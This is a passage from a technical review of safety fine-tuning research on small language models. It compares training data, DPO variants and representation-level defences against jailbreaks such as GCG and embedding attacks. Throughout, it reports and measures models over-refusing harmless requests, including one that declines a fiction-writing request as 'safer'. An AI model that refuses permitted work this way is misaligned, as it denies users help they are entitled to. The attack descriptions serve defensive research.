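The model trained only on harmful requests refused more than half of the harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. Adding the harmless parts of the training data cut that refusal rate to 1.6 per cent, while the ASR on real jailbreaks rose by only 1.5 points. Training on plain pairs alone left the ASR on jailbreaks at 57.5 per cent, so a model can refuse nearly every plain harmful request and still answer most of them when they are written as jailbreaks.

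Harmless examples also seem to have improved safety in one case. Among models trained only on adversarial prompts, the one whose training data included harmless prompts complied with 20.8 per cent of plain harmful requests, compared with 32.1 per cent for the one trained only on harmful prompts. A likely reason is that a model trained only on harmful jailbreaks can get every training example right by refusing any elaborately disguised request, which does not help it refuse plain ones. When the data also include harmless requests in the same disguises, the model has to learn to tell harmful requests from harmless ones by their content.

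XSTest refusal rates stayed between 6 and 10 per cent in every row, although these models were trained on far more refusals than the LLaMA model that mishandled over half of a similar test. The number of refusals in the training data therefore does not by itself determine over-refusal. The Llama 2 models may have over-refused less because they were trained on 300,000 ordinary instructions, compared with 20,000 in Bianchi and colleagues' experiment. The two teams used different versions of XSTest and different scoring methods, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

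### Choosing prompts by the model's own failures

Few developers of small models will train on 200,000 safety examples. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) looked for a much smaller set by finding the prompts on which a particular model fails. They ran the procedure on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already safety-trained.

The procedure starts with 5,000 harmful jailbreaks from WildJailbreak's training data. The target model writes 64 answers to each one, with random sampling so that the answers vary. Three judge models label every answer, and the majority decides. The hardness score of a prompt is the share of its answers that the judges call harmful:

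h = (number of harmful answers) / 64

If 16 of the model's 64 answers to a disguised version of the flatmate question are harmful, the prompt's score is 0.25. The researchers kept only prompts with scores strictly between 0 and 1. A score of 0 means that the model gave no harmful answers, and a score of 1 means that it gave no safe answer to imitate. This left 2,488 prompts for the 3B model and 2,388 for the 8B model. Almost all the discarded prompts had a score of 0. Only eight for the 3B model and five for the 8B model had a score of 1.

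For each remaining prompt, the researchers picked one of the model's own safe answers at random as the training target. The model therefore learned to give consistently a response that it already gave some of the time, and no outside model wrote any of the text. They then compared five training runs on each model, all using LoRA:

- Hard: the hardest half of the prompts, in descending order of hardness.
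- Random: a random half of the prompts.
- Control: the same number of plain harmless prompts, with the model's own answers.
- Hard-Mixed: the Hard prompts, alternating one to one with harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks.
- Random-Mixed: the Random prompts, alternating in the same way.

Each prompt had the same target answer in every run that used it, so the Hard and Random runs differ only in which prompts they contain and in what order, and each mixed run contains the same harmful half as its unmixed counterpart. For the 3B model, the hardest half consists of the 1,244 prompts on which it failed at least 8 times in 64. For the 8B model, it consists of the prompts on which that model failed at least 6 times in 64.

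The ASR figures below and the refusal rates for harmless jailbreak-like prompts come from WildJailbreak's test set. The plain harmless prompts come from WildGuardMix. The second control has as many training prompts as the mixed runs.

| Training | 3B: ASR | 3B: refusals, jailbreak-like | 3B: refusals, plain | 8B: ASR | 8B: refusals, jailbreak-like | 8B: refusals, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
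| None | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Control | 11.8% | 17.6% | 4.1% | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| Hard | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Random | 0.9% | 91.4% | 43.5% | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Control, double length | 15.7% | 15.2% | 3.9% | 13.6% | 30.5% | 5.5% |
| Hard-Mixed | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random-Mixed | 6.8% | 52.4% | 13.7% | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

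Training on harmful prompts alone cut the 3B model's attack success rate from 20.1 per cent to about 1 per cent. It also made the model refuse far more harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. Refusals rose from 14.3 per cent to at least 90 per cent on one set of these prompts, and from 21.8 per cent to between 92 and 94 per cent on those in WildGuardMix. The model also refused about half of ordinary harmless prompts, which brought it close to the hypothetical model that refuses everything.

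In the control runs, fine-tuning on harmless prompts barely changed the 3B model's refusals, so the harmful training prompts must have caused the over-refusal. But the control also lowered the 3B model's ASR from 20.1 to 11.8 per cent, even though its training data contained no safety examples. It slightly raised the 8B model's ASR, and it made both models less safe on ClearHarm, a third test set of plainly harmful requests. An ASR can evidently shift by several points for reasons unrelated to safety data. The Hard run lowered the 3B model's ASR by 19 points from its level before fine-tuning, but by only 10.7 points relative to the control.

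### What mixing repairs, and for which model

Adding harmless jailbreak-like prompts to the training data partly reversed the over-refusal. On the 3B model, refusals of such prompts fell by 24 points in the Hard comparison and 39 in the Random one, while the ASR rose by 2.3 and 5.9 points respectively. Refusals of plain harmless prompts fell by more than half on both models. The 3B models trained with the added prompts still refused more than half of the harmless jailbreak-like prompts, about four times as many as before any training.

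Gupta and colleagues write that after mixing, all three safety tests still show ASRs well below those of the starting models. Their figures support this for the 3B model but not entirely for the 8B one. On harmful WildGuardMix jailbreaks, the 8B model's ASR was 3.2 per cent at the start, 2.9 per cent after the Hard-Mixed run and 4.4 per cent after the Random-Mixed run. Its refusals of WildGuardMix's harmless jailbreak-like prompts rose from 20.2 per cent to 51.2 and 39.8 per cent respectively. On that test the 8B model became much less helpful with no clear gain in safety, probably because it had so few failures left to correct.

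The smaller model started out less safe than the larger one, and every safety run left it with a lower ASR and more refusals of harmless jailbreak-like prompts. Trading more helpfulness for more safety may not fully explain the extra refusals, because in the mixed runs the smaller model refused more of these prompts even at a similar ASR. After the Random-Mixed run, the 3B model had an ASR of 6.8 per cent and refused 52.4 per cent of the harmless prompts. The 8B model's two mixed runs gave ASRs of 5.1 and 7.9 per cent, with refusal rates of 49.0 and 30.0 per cent. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the smaller model has less capacity to tell harmful requests from ones that only look suspicious. Differences in Meta's earlier training could also be responsible, since the comparison covers only two models, from different releases of the Llama 3 family.

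Mixing worked much better in *WildTeaming at Scale*, whose 7-billion-parameter model refused only 1.6 per cent of harmless jailbreak-like prompts. This may be because that team used about 40 times as many of these prompts as Gupta and colleagues, together with 300,000 ordinary instructions, and started from a pre-trained model that had not yet learned to refuse. A filter may also have limited how much mixing helped Gupta and colleagues. They sampled four answers to each harmless prompt and kept the prompt only if the model complied at least once. On the 8B model this removed 9 per cent of the prompts. If each answer had had the same 17.5 per cent chance of being a refusal, which was the measured average, the filter would have removed only about 0.1 per cent. The model was therefore refusing certain harmless prompts nearly every time, and the filter excluded those prompts from training. The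 researchers could have kept them by using answers written by another model.

### What the target response should contain

A safe response must at least decline the harmful request clearly, and some widely used datasets include responses that don't. The WildJailbreak team added public safety data to the ordinary instructions, including collections in which people had chosen the better of two responses, and trained on the preferred responses as examples to imitate. The resulting ASR on HarmBench was 66.0 per cent, higher than the 59.1 per cent for ordinary instructions alone. The team attributes this to the preference data, in which the chosen response only has to be better than the other and both may be poor.

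Bianchi and colleagues give an example from one of these collections. A user asks whether morning or night is the better time to steal from a convenience store, and the assistant replies that it isn't familiar with stealing convenience store items. A chat model trained partly on this collection often responded to malicious instructions by claiming not to understand them. Such a pair may still be useful in DPO, but SFT teaches the model to produce the evasive reply.

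A more ambitious approach includes reasoning about safety in the response. For the flatmate question, a bare refusal might be "I can't help with that." A reasoned response first explains that the user wants access to another person's private messages and that a privacy rule forbids helping with this, then declines. To create such responses, researchers give a stronger model, the teacher, the request and a written safety policy. They then train the small model on the request, the reasoning and the answer, but leave out the policy, so the small model has to learn to recall the relevant rule by itself.

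Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EASE*, tested this on two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and on Llama-3.2-3B. They compared refusal training, which uses only the final answers, with training to reason about every request. Their own method, EASE, teaches the model to reason only when it needs to, in two phases:

1. The model learns to reason from up to 10,000 plain harmful requests, with responses from a 14-billion-parameter teacher. A judge model removes any harmful responses.
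2. The researchers test the original model on 10,000 WildJailbreak jailbreaks and select 1,500 that it answered harmfully. They then train the model from the first phase to reason about those 1,500, to refuse 1,000 plain harmful requests directly, and to answer 1,750 ordinary requests directly.

The last column below gives the average length of an answer to HellaSwag, a harmless multiple-choice test, across the three models.

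| Training | ASR, Qwen 1.5B | ASR, Qwen 3B | ASR, Llama 3B | Tokens per harmless answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8% | 46.7% | 32.5% | 27–37 |
| Refusals only | 23.3% | 18.5% | 12.7% | 27–30 |
| Reasoning on every request | 11.7% | 11.2% | 11.1% | 317–340 |
| EASE | 6.9% | 5.4% | 3.4% | 31–35 |

Reasoning about every request halved the smaller Qwen model's ASR on WildJailbreak relative to refusal training, but lowered the Llama model's by only 1.6 points. Reasoning also made answers to harmless prompts about ten times as long. A phone that generates 20 tokens per second would need about 16 seconds to answer a multiple-choice question that previously took under 2. EASE avoided nearly all of this extra length. With EASE, the models reasoned about roughly 80 per cent of WildJailbreak prompts, fewer than 5 per cent of plain harmful requests, and none of the general test questions. Their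 answers to jailbreaks averaged 333 to 367 tokens, still shorter than those of the untrained models, because the untrained models often wrote out the harmful answer in full.

EASE's low ASRs should be treated with some caution. Its second phase trains the models on WildJailbreak prompts, which are similar in style to the test prompts. On a set of real jailbreaks from online forums, EASE's ASR for the 1.5B model was 3.45 per cent, somewhat worse than the 2.15 per cent for reasoning about everything. Shi and colleagues also used the same judge, Llama-Guard-3-8B, to filter the training responses, find the model's failures and score the final tests.

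More seriously, EASE did not test over-refusal. Its training data contain ordinary harmless requests but no harmless requests that look like jailbreaks. A model trained on them could learn to answer any elaborate role-play with a paragraph of reasoning and then a refusal, and its ASR would still look excellent. One published response suggests this may be happening. A user who claims to be writing a novel asks for an example of a threatening letter to a minority group. The model trained to reason about everything considers offering a general, educational scenario, then decides that refusing is safer. Refusing may be right in that case, but the model applies the same caution to any request it is unsure about. The unmixed runs by Gupta and colleagues show how far such caution can spread in a model of this size.

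### Two answers about reasoning

Reasoning had a weaker role in experiments with a different data set. For *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) began with about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed duplicates until 41,000 remained. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, wrote a reasoned response to each, and GPT-4o scored the responses on safety, use of the right policy and soundness of reasoning. Of these, 2,368 received full marks on all three, and the researchers reduced them to 1,000 while keeping a balance of topics and sources. AI models, not people, wrote and selected the responses used for supervised fine-tuning.

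The researchers used the 1,000 examples, with and without the reasoning, to train both reasoning models, which write out reasoning before every answer, and ordinary instruction-tuned models, which answer directly. The figures below are average ASRs over four test sets, converted from the safety rates Wang and colleagues report.

| Starting model | Before training | With reasoning | Answers only |
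|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 64.2% | 9.7% | 45.9% |
| Qwen 7B, reasoning | 54.6% | 6.7% | 20.8% |
| Llama 8B, reasoning | 44.3% | 5.4% | 10.5% |
| Qwen 1.5B, ordinary | 18.4% | 5.9% | 5.1% |
| Qwen 7B, ordinary | 19.3% | 6.2% | 2.5% |
| Llama 8B, ordinary | 15.0% | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Removing the reasoning from the training data removed most of the benefit for the smallest reasoning model. A reasoning model writes a long train of thought before it answers, and it doesn't learn what to think about when a request is harmful if the training examples contain only answers. The ordinary models did at least as well when trained on answers alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that the reasoning format is unfamiliar to these models and disturbs the safety behaviour they already have.

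These results conflict with those of Shi and colleagues in EASE, although both teams started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. On WildJailbreak prompts, EASE reports ASRs of 23.3 per cent after training on refusals only and 11.7 per cent after training with reasoning on every request. STAR-1 reports 7.2 per cent after training on answers only and 10.4 per cent with reasoning. STAR-1 used only 250 of these prompts, so its 3.2-point difference amounts to eight prompts and may be chance. The two papers' ASRs are close for training with reasoning, but for training without it, EASE's is about three times STAR-1's.

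Better data could explain this. STAR-1's answers were strictly selected, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote them after reasoning about the policy, so even without the reasoning they may be clearer than the refusals in EASE's comparison. Alternatively, the STAR-1 model may have refused more requests of every kind. Neither team reports how often its version of this model refused harmless requests that look like jailbreaks, and that figure is needed to separate the two explanations. Reasoning models clearly need reasoned responses, but without that figure it is unclear whether ordinary small models do too.

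Wang and colleagues found over-refusal in their reasoning models and tried a remedy similar to the harmless parts of WildJailbreak. They used GPT-4o to rewrite the 1,000 harmful requests as similar but harmless ones, and 915 remained with helpful answers after filtering. Adding these to the training data lowered refusals on XSTest from 31.1 to 21.9 per cent, averaged over two models and counting a partial refusal as half, but raised the average ASR from 6.0 to 9.7 per cent. The two models appear to be the 7- and 8-billion-parameter ones, because their averages match those reported before the change, so the effect on the 1.5B model is unknown.

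### Quantity, difficulty and content

In STAR-1's experiments with the 1.5B reasoning model, adding examples lowered the average ASR, but choosing better ones lowered it more. Training on 1,000 examples from SafeChain, an earlier reasoning-based collection, gave an average ASR of 33.9 per cent, and training on all 40,000 gave 28.7 per cent. Training on 1,000 STAR-1 examples with middling scores from GPT-4o gave 24.0 per cent, and training on the 1,000 with full marks gave 9.7 per cent. Choosing better examples thus lowered the ASR by 14.3 points, nearly three times the 5.2-point reduction from using 40 times as many SafeChain examples. Some of that gain may have come from balance, because STAR-1 evened out topics and sources only after selecting the examples with full marks.

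Large numbers of safety examples matter more when the model must handle every kind of request well. The WildJailbreak paper measured a combined score for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, both plain and adversarial. Just 2,000 safety examples improved the score significantly, but exceeding 95 per cent took up to 60,000, mixed with 150,000 ordinary instructions. The results are compatible if a model can learn to refuse from a few hundred examples but needs many more to learn when not to refuse.

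Gupta and colleagues tested the effect of prompt difficulty most clearly, because they kept the target responses fixed. In the mixed runs, training on the hardest half of the prompts gave a lower ASR than training on a random half, by 3.4 points on the 3B model and 2.8 on the 8B model. A random half contains only about half as many of the hardest prompts, and the model had little to correct on the easy ones, most of which it answered harmfully at most 3 times in 64. Similarly, when Shi and colleagues replaced their 1,500 selected failures with randomly chosen prompts, the model became less safe.

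The hardest prompts also produced more over-refusal in the mixed runs, by 14 points on the 3B model's WildJailbreak prompts and 19 on the 8B model's. A developer who selects hard harmful prompts may therefore need equally hard harmless ones, the ones the model wrongly refuses most often. Gupta and colleagues ranked only the harmful prompts. A next experiment could rank the harmless ones too, which would take little extra compute because the model already generates several answers to each.

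There is less evidence on what the responses should say. The comparisons with and without reasoning keep the final answers roughly constant, and none of these experiments varies the refusal itself. The target responses ranged from a one-line apology to a detailed explanation, and came from GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-R1 or the model in training. Each team also changed the prompts, the number of examples and the starting model, so differences between their results cannot show which style works best. *WildTeaming at Scale* lists the choice between direct and elaborated refusals as an open question, along with the choice between SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. For a small model, a modest experiment could answer the question about refusals by pairing the same 1,000 prompts with three sets of responses: a bare refusal, a refusal with a reason, and a refusal with a safe alternative, such as the suggestion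 to talk to the flatmate.

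## Experiments with contrastive objectives

Contrastive objectives need examples of what the model should avoid, which safe instruction pairs do not include. One family of these objectives compares whole responses, as DPO does, and the other compares the representations of harmful and harmless text. The second family can work without refusals in the training data.

### Training on harmful answers alone

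Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2025), in *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, used no safe answers. They fine-tuned four pre-trained models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on 20,000 ordinary instructions with good answers and up to 1,000 harmful requests with harmful answers. A penalty pushed the models away from the harmful answers, which are easy to collect. To collect them, the researchers first tuned a copy of each model on ordinary instructions, after which it answered harmful requests, and kept 1,000 of its replies that OpenAI's moderation service flagged.

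They compared two penalties. The likelihood penalty for a harmful answer y⁻ is:

−log(1 − π(y⁻|x))

The penalty is 1.2 if the model gives the answer a probability of 0.7, and about 0.1 if the probability is 0.1. It applies only to that exact wording, so it doesn't cover the same answer with "open her phone" instead of "unlock her phone".

The semantic loss takes meaning into account by using the earth mover's distance. This measures the least work needed to turn one probability distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved between tokens multiplied by the distance between them. That distance depends on the angle between the tokens' embeddings, the vectors that represent them in the model. The exact earth mover's distance takes too long to compute, so Lu and colleagues derive a lower bound and maximise that. At each position in a harmful answer, they average the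 embeddings of all possible next tokens, weighted by the model's probabilities, and push this average away from the embedding of the harmful token. Shifting probability from "unlock" to "open" barely moves the average, so the loss falls noticeably only if the model shifts towards words with a different meaning.

The table compares both penalties with Bianchi and colleagues' method of imitating safe answers. It shows how many harmful responses the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA gave to 518 harmful requests from four test sets.

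| Safety examples in training | Imitating safe answers | Likelihood penalty | Semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 500 | 27 | 13 | 1 |
| 300 | 50 | 12 | 4 |
| 100 | 80 | 55 | 5 |

With 1,000 examples, all three methods work well on these requests. With 100, imitation leaves 80 harmful responses, while the semantic loss leaves only 5. The gap is nearly the same for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, at 75 against 6. Most of imitation's failures come from one test set about hateful speech, so the gap might be smaller on other topics. The result agrees with the earlier calculation that lowering a response's probability has the largest effect when the model is likely to write it, since the model itself wrote these harmful answers.

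Training with the semantic loss did not make the model's general answers worse. A GPT-4o mini judge preferred them to an older OpenAI model's answers 57.4 per cent of the time, compared with 56.1 per cent for the model trained with ordinary instruction tuning.

The models also learned to over-refuse, although none of their safety examples contained a refusal. As training made them safer, they refused more of XSTest's harmless prompts, and this trade-off followed the same curve for all three methods. Lu and colleagues conclude that refusals in the training data are not the reason for over-refusal. Their results show that a model can over-refuse without such examples, but the choice of data still matters, because WildJailbreak's harmless prompts greatly reduced over-refusal in a model of the same size.

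Lu and colleagues tried a similar remedy without success. They added 3,335 harmless prompts that reused alarming words from the harmful ones, with answers from another model, Mixtral. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA became less safe under both penalties, and when they raised the weight of the penalty, the model began to answer in languages other than English. They suspect the AI-generated training text was to blame, but WildJailbreak is also AI-generated. A more likely cause is that the harmful requests had no target answer. The added examples encouraged the model to answer any prompt containing those words, while the penalty discouraged particular answers without providing a better one.

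### Adding harmful answers to safe ones

*Refining Positive and Toxic Samples for Dual Safety Self-Alignment of LLMs* (Xu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) measures what harmful answers add to training on safe ones. A pre-trained 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 wrote its own training data. Starting from fewer than 50 human annotations, it produced 16,020 instructions on unsafe topics, each with a safe response and an extremely harmful one.

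The loss combines SFT on the safe response with a likelihood penalty on each token of the harmful response, at a weight of 0.4. The penalty starts at the first token where the two responses differ. Otherwise, the penalty would work against SFT on any opening tokens that the responses share.

In the table, a lower harm score means safer answers. The other columns show how often the model picks the better of two given answers in tests of harmlessness and helpfulness.

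| Training | Harm score | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.21 | 74.1% | 81.4% |
| SFT on safe answers | 0.43 | 98.3% | 76.3% |
| SFT plus penalty on harmful answers | 0.30 | 98.3% | 81.4% |
| KTO on the same data | 0.44 | 89.7% | 78.0% |
| DPO on the same data | 1.12 | 77.6% | 79.7% |

Imitation alone lowered the harm score by 1.78 points, and adding the harmful answers lowered it by another 0.13, about 7 per cent of the total improvement. The harmful answers' effect on helpfulness looks more important, because they restored the 5 points lost in SFT. But the percentages are consistent with a test of 59 questions, on which 5 points is three questions. Xu and colleagues also report that their full method cut the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak, from 29.4 to 0.5 per cent. They give no such figure for SFT alone, so it is unclear how much of that reduction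 came from the harmful answers.

DPO used the same pairs as the full method but did much worse than plain imitation. This may be because DPO trains the model only to widen the gap in likelihood between the preferred and rejected responses, and this model had not yet learned to write refusals. An unsuitable learning rate or β could also be responsible.

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, KTO, which marks each response separately as desirable or undesirable, almost matched SFT's harm score. In those by Lu, Sinha and Varakantham, it left models much less safe than either penalty did. Lu and colleagues' desirable examples were all answers to ordinary requests, whereas Xu and colleagues included safe answers to harmful ones. These results suggest that preference losses need good examples of the safe behaviour they are meant to strengthen.

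### When DPO makes refusals less likely

DPO can make both responses in a pair less likely, even as the gap between them widens. This effect is called likelihood displacement, and the lost probability goes to other responses.

A small calculation shows how training can make a model refuse less. To predict a token, the model computes a vector h from the text so far. Each token has an output vector w, and its logit is the dot product w · h. Suppose the preferred response is "No", the rejected one is "Sorry", and a harmful answer would begin with "Sure". If training changes only h, DPO moves it in the direction w(No) − w(Sorry). Every other token's logit then changes too, depending on how well its output vector lines up with that direction, so the logit of "Sure" can rise.

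The two refusals have similar output vectors, and subtracting one from the other cancels the part they share. The invented vectors below differ by (2, 1) − (2, 2) = (0, −1), and the training step moves h by half of that.

| First token | Output vector | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (preferred) | (2, 1) | −0.5 | 40% | 26% |
| "Sorry" (rejected) | (2, 2) | −1.0 | 40% | 16% |
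| "Sure" (harmful) | (−2, −2) | +1.0 | 20% | 58% |

The DPO loss has improved because "No" is now more probable relative to "Sorry", but the total probability of refusing has fallen from 80 to 42 per cent. If the rejected response were the harmful "Sure", the same vectors would make both refusals more likely. SFT on "No" would also make both more likely, so adding an SFT term to the loss is one protection against this fall.

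Pairs of two acceptable responses are common in ordinary preference data. Xu and colleagues measured the average cosine distance between the two responses in a pair, which grows with the angle between their vectors. The average was 0.28 for a preference dataset and 0.38 for their own pairs of safe and extremely harmful answers. A developer who tracks only the gap during training will not notice the problem, because the gap widens as intended. Tracking the probability of the preferred response would reveal it.

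### Two ways of reweighting DPO

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that DPO's equal push on both responses leads to overfitting when a model understands one response better than the other. They measure understanding by how much the model's average uncertainty about the next token falls once it sees the request, a quantity they call mutual information. Their method, B-DPO, then gives the better understood response a smaller weight:

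λ⁺ = 2·I(x, y⁻)ᵅ / [I(x, y⁺)ᵅ + I(x, y⁻)ᵅ]

Here I is the mutual information, λ⁺ is the weight of the preferred response, and λ⁻ = 2 − λ⁺ is the weight of the rejected one. The researchers set α to 1.5. If the preferred response has twice the mutual information of the rejected one, its weight is 0.52 and the rejected response's weight is 1.48. A scaling factor keeps the overall size of the update close to that of ordinary DPO.

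Three models with 7 billion parameters each were trained on 10,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful requests. The figures are attack success rates (ASRs) on StrongREJECT's plain harmful requests, converted from the paper's safety scores. SafeDPO is an earlier variant with an extra term for harmful requests.

| Training | Qwen2 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 52.9% | 32.5% |
| DPO | 16.0% | 29.7% | 21.2% |
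| SafeDPO | 13.5% | 27.8% | 19.5% |
| B-DPO | 8.0% | 26.5% | 14.4% |

B-DPO performs best on all three models, though on Mistral ordinary DPO provides most of the improvement. On Mistral, the two methods differ most against GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of tokens to add to a prompt. Ordinary DPO raised the attack's success rate from 23 to 35 per cent, while B-DPO lowered it to 18 per cent. Likelihood displacement could have caused the increase under ordinary DPO, but so could a change in the model that happened to make the attack's strings more effective.

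The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the method. Zhao and colleagues split the training pairs into two halves, one with small differences in mutual information and one with large differences. Mistral was safer after DPO on the first half than on the second, but by only 1.28 points, or four of StrongREJECT's 313 requests. On Qwen2, the weights alone improved ordinary DPO by 1.3 points and the scaling factor alone by 2.6, while the two together improved it by 8.0. B-DPO's effect on over-refusal is also unclear, because the researchers used only the harmful prompts in XSTest.

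Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, weight parts of a response differently. Their experiments include a small model, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The models write out their reasoning before answering, and sometimes the reasoning is sound but the answer is harmful, or the reverse. These mixed cases made up about 15 per cent of failures after SFT.

The method, AW-DPO, starts from such a model, which writes several responses to harmful jailbreaks from WildJailbreak. A judge model scores the harmfulness of the reasoning, the answer and the whole response. Two responses form a pair if their overall scores differ enough. AW-DPO then computes one DPO loss for the reasoning and one for the answer, and weights each by its share of the difference in harmfulness. For example, if the reasoning scores differ by 1 and the answer scores by 4, the reasoning loss has a weight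 of 0.2 and the answer loss 0.8.

The table shows the 3-billion-parameter model's results at each stage. The average ASR covers plain requests and 20 kinds of jailbreak from SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests in 44 categories. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Training | Average ASR | ASR on plain requests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 40.7% | 71.6% | 29.1% |
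| SFT, ordinary data | 32.0% | 63.9% | 51.6% |
| SFT, safety data added | 11.3% | 21.1% | 52.0% |
| SFT, safety data with reasoning | 7.6% | 13.4% | 51.6% |
| The same, then DPO | 1.0% | 2.7% | 50.6% |
| The same, then AW-DPO | 0.6% | 1.1% | 48.5% |

DPO removed most of the failures that SFT had left. The new weights removed a few more but lowered the MMLU score by two points. A small gain is plausible, since the weights target only the mixed cases. But DPO's gain does not come from contrast alone, because that stage also added new jailbreaks and a judge's choices to the training data.

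The weights mattered more for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Ordinary DPO raised its average ASR from 7.6 to 9.1 per cent, because its ASR on translated requests rose from 7.8 to 26.4 per cent. AW-DPO brought the average down to 3.4 per cent. On Mistral, AW-DPO also appears to avoid a 14-point loss of general ability under ordinary DPO. But the paper lists the same MMLU average and spread for DPO on Mistral and on Llama 2, so one entry may be a copying error.

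Hu and colleagues also trained the 3-billion-parameter model on pairs written by Llama 2. The average ASR was 1.9 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent when the model wrote its own pairs. The 8-billion-parameter Llama and Mistral showed the same pattern. This fits the prediction that rejected answers work better when the model in training wrote them, although the preferred answers also differed between the two sets. The Llama 2 pairs still worked well, which helps developers who cannot generate new ones.

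The learning rate could matter more than the weights. When the researchers multiplied it by five, the small model's average ASR rose to 6.9 per cent and its MMLU accuracy fell to 26.1 per cent, close to random guessing among four options.

### Circuit breakers and RepBend

The second family of contrastive objectives trains the model's internal representations, which are the vectors h that each layer produces for every token. A jailbreak changes the words of a request, but the vectors for the harmful content may stay similar. If training disrupts those vectors, the model may fail to produce the harmful answer no matter how the attacker phrases the request.

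Circuit breakers, a method from 2024, compare a frozen copy of the model with the copy in training. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, write its loss as:

L_CB = α · ‖h_b − h′_b‖² + β · ReLU(cos(h_h, h′_h))

The frozen copy of the model produces the vectors h, and the copy in training produces h′. The subscript b marks a harmless request with its answer, and the subscript h marks a harmful request with a harmful answer. The first term is the squared distance between the old and new vectors for harmless text, so it keeps the model's behaviour on that text unchanged. The second term uses the cosine of the angle between the old and new vectors for harmful text. ReLU(u) is u if u is positive and 0 otherwise. The two vectors start out identical, so their cosine is 1. Training turns the new vector away from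 the old one until they are at right angles, where the cosine is 0 and the term stops affecting the new vector.

The loss pushes the harmful vector away from its old direction without specifying a new one. The layers above then receive a vector they may never have learned to process, so the model often produces incoherent text.

RepBend, a 2025 method, keeps the same idea but measures Euclidean distance instead of the angle. It also pulls the new harmful vectors towards one another. Distance has no upper limit, so training can keep lowering the loss indefinitely by pushing harmful vectors further away. Developers therefore have to stop the run at the right moment.

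### The triplet loss

Simko and colleagues replace these absolute targets with relative ones. A triplet loss takes an anchor a, a positive example p that should be near it and a negative example n that should be farther away:

L = ReLU(d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m)

Here d is a distance and m is a margin. Suppose the anchor is 0.6 from the positive and 0.4 from the negative, and the margin is 0.3. The loss is 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.5, so training moves the vectors. If the distances become 0.2 and 0.9, the sum is −0.4, so the loss is 0 and training stops moving them. The margin sets this stopping point, which RepBend lacks.

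The method uses two kinds of triplet. For harmful text, the anchor is the new harmful vector, the positive is the average of the new harmful vectors in the batch, and the negative is the anchor's own old vector. For harmless text, the anchor is the new harmless vector, the positive is its old version, and the negative is again the average new harmful vector. The full loss is:

L = α · L_harmless + β · L_harmful + γ · KL

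L_harmless and L_harmful are the average triplet losses for harmless and harmful text. The KL term penalises changes to the model's token probabilities on harmless text.

| Effect the loss aims for | Circuit breakers | RepBend | Triplet loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep harmless vectors where they were | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Move harmful vectors away from where they were | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gather harmful vectors together | No | Yes | Yes |
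| Separate harmless from harmful vectors | No | No | Yes |

One version of the method adds adversarial hard negatives. A hard negative is an example that the model easily confuses with the opposite class. Most chat models already refuse plain harmful requests, so the vectors for such requests may differ from those behind a successful jailbreak. Simko and colleagues therefore insert a small trainable module between two layers and train it to make the model produce harmful answers. Vectors from the attacked model make up 30 per cent of the harmful examples. The researchers train a new module at a random layer every 30 steps, so the model cannot adapt to a single attack.

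### Results on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters

Simko and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless samples. The harmful samples came from WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, and the harmless ones from UltraChat, a collection of conversations on topics such as art and history.

The table covers two attacks on the Llama model. The researchers ran REINFORCE-GCG, a stronger version of GCG, on 80 harmful requests. The embedding attack changes the vectors that enter the model instead of the text, so it requires access to the weights, which anyone who downloads an open model has. They ran it on 41 requests, tried six configurations for each request, and counted the most harmful result.

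| Llama 3 8B | REINFORCE-GCG, HarmBench judge | REINFORCE-GCG, StrongREJECT judge | Embedding attack, HarmBench judge | Embedding attack, StrongREJECT judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.5% | 40.0% | 100% | 90.2% |
| Circuit breakers | 13.8% | 3.8% | 90.2% | 29.3% |
| RepBend | 11.3% | 6.3% | 73.2% | 39.0% |
| Triplet loss | 0% | 0% | 65.9% | 12.2% |
| Triplet loss with hard negatives | 3.8% | 2.5% | 75.6% | 4.9% |

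The paper's summary gives two main results as reductions for the Llama model, from 29 to 5 per cent on embedding attacks and from 14 to 0 per cent on REINFORCE-GCG, but both starting figures are for the circuit-breaker version. The original model's figures were 90 and 53 per cent. The two results also come from different judges and different versions of the method, and neither version achieved both. The 5 per cent was measured with the StrongREJECT judge on the version with hard negatives, and the 0 per cent with HarmBench's judge on the version without them.

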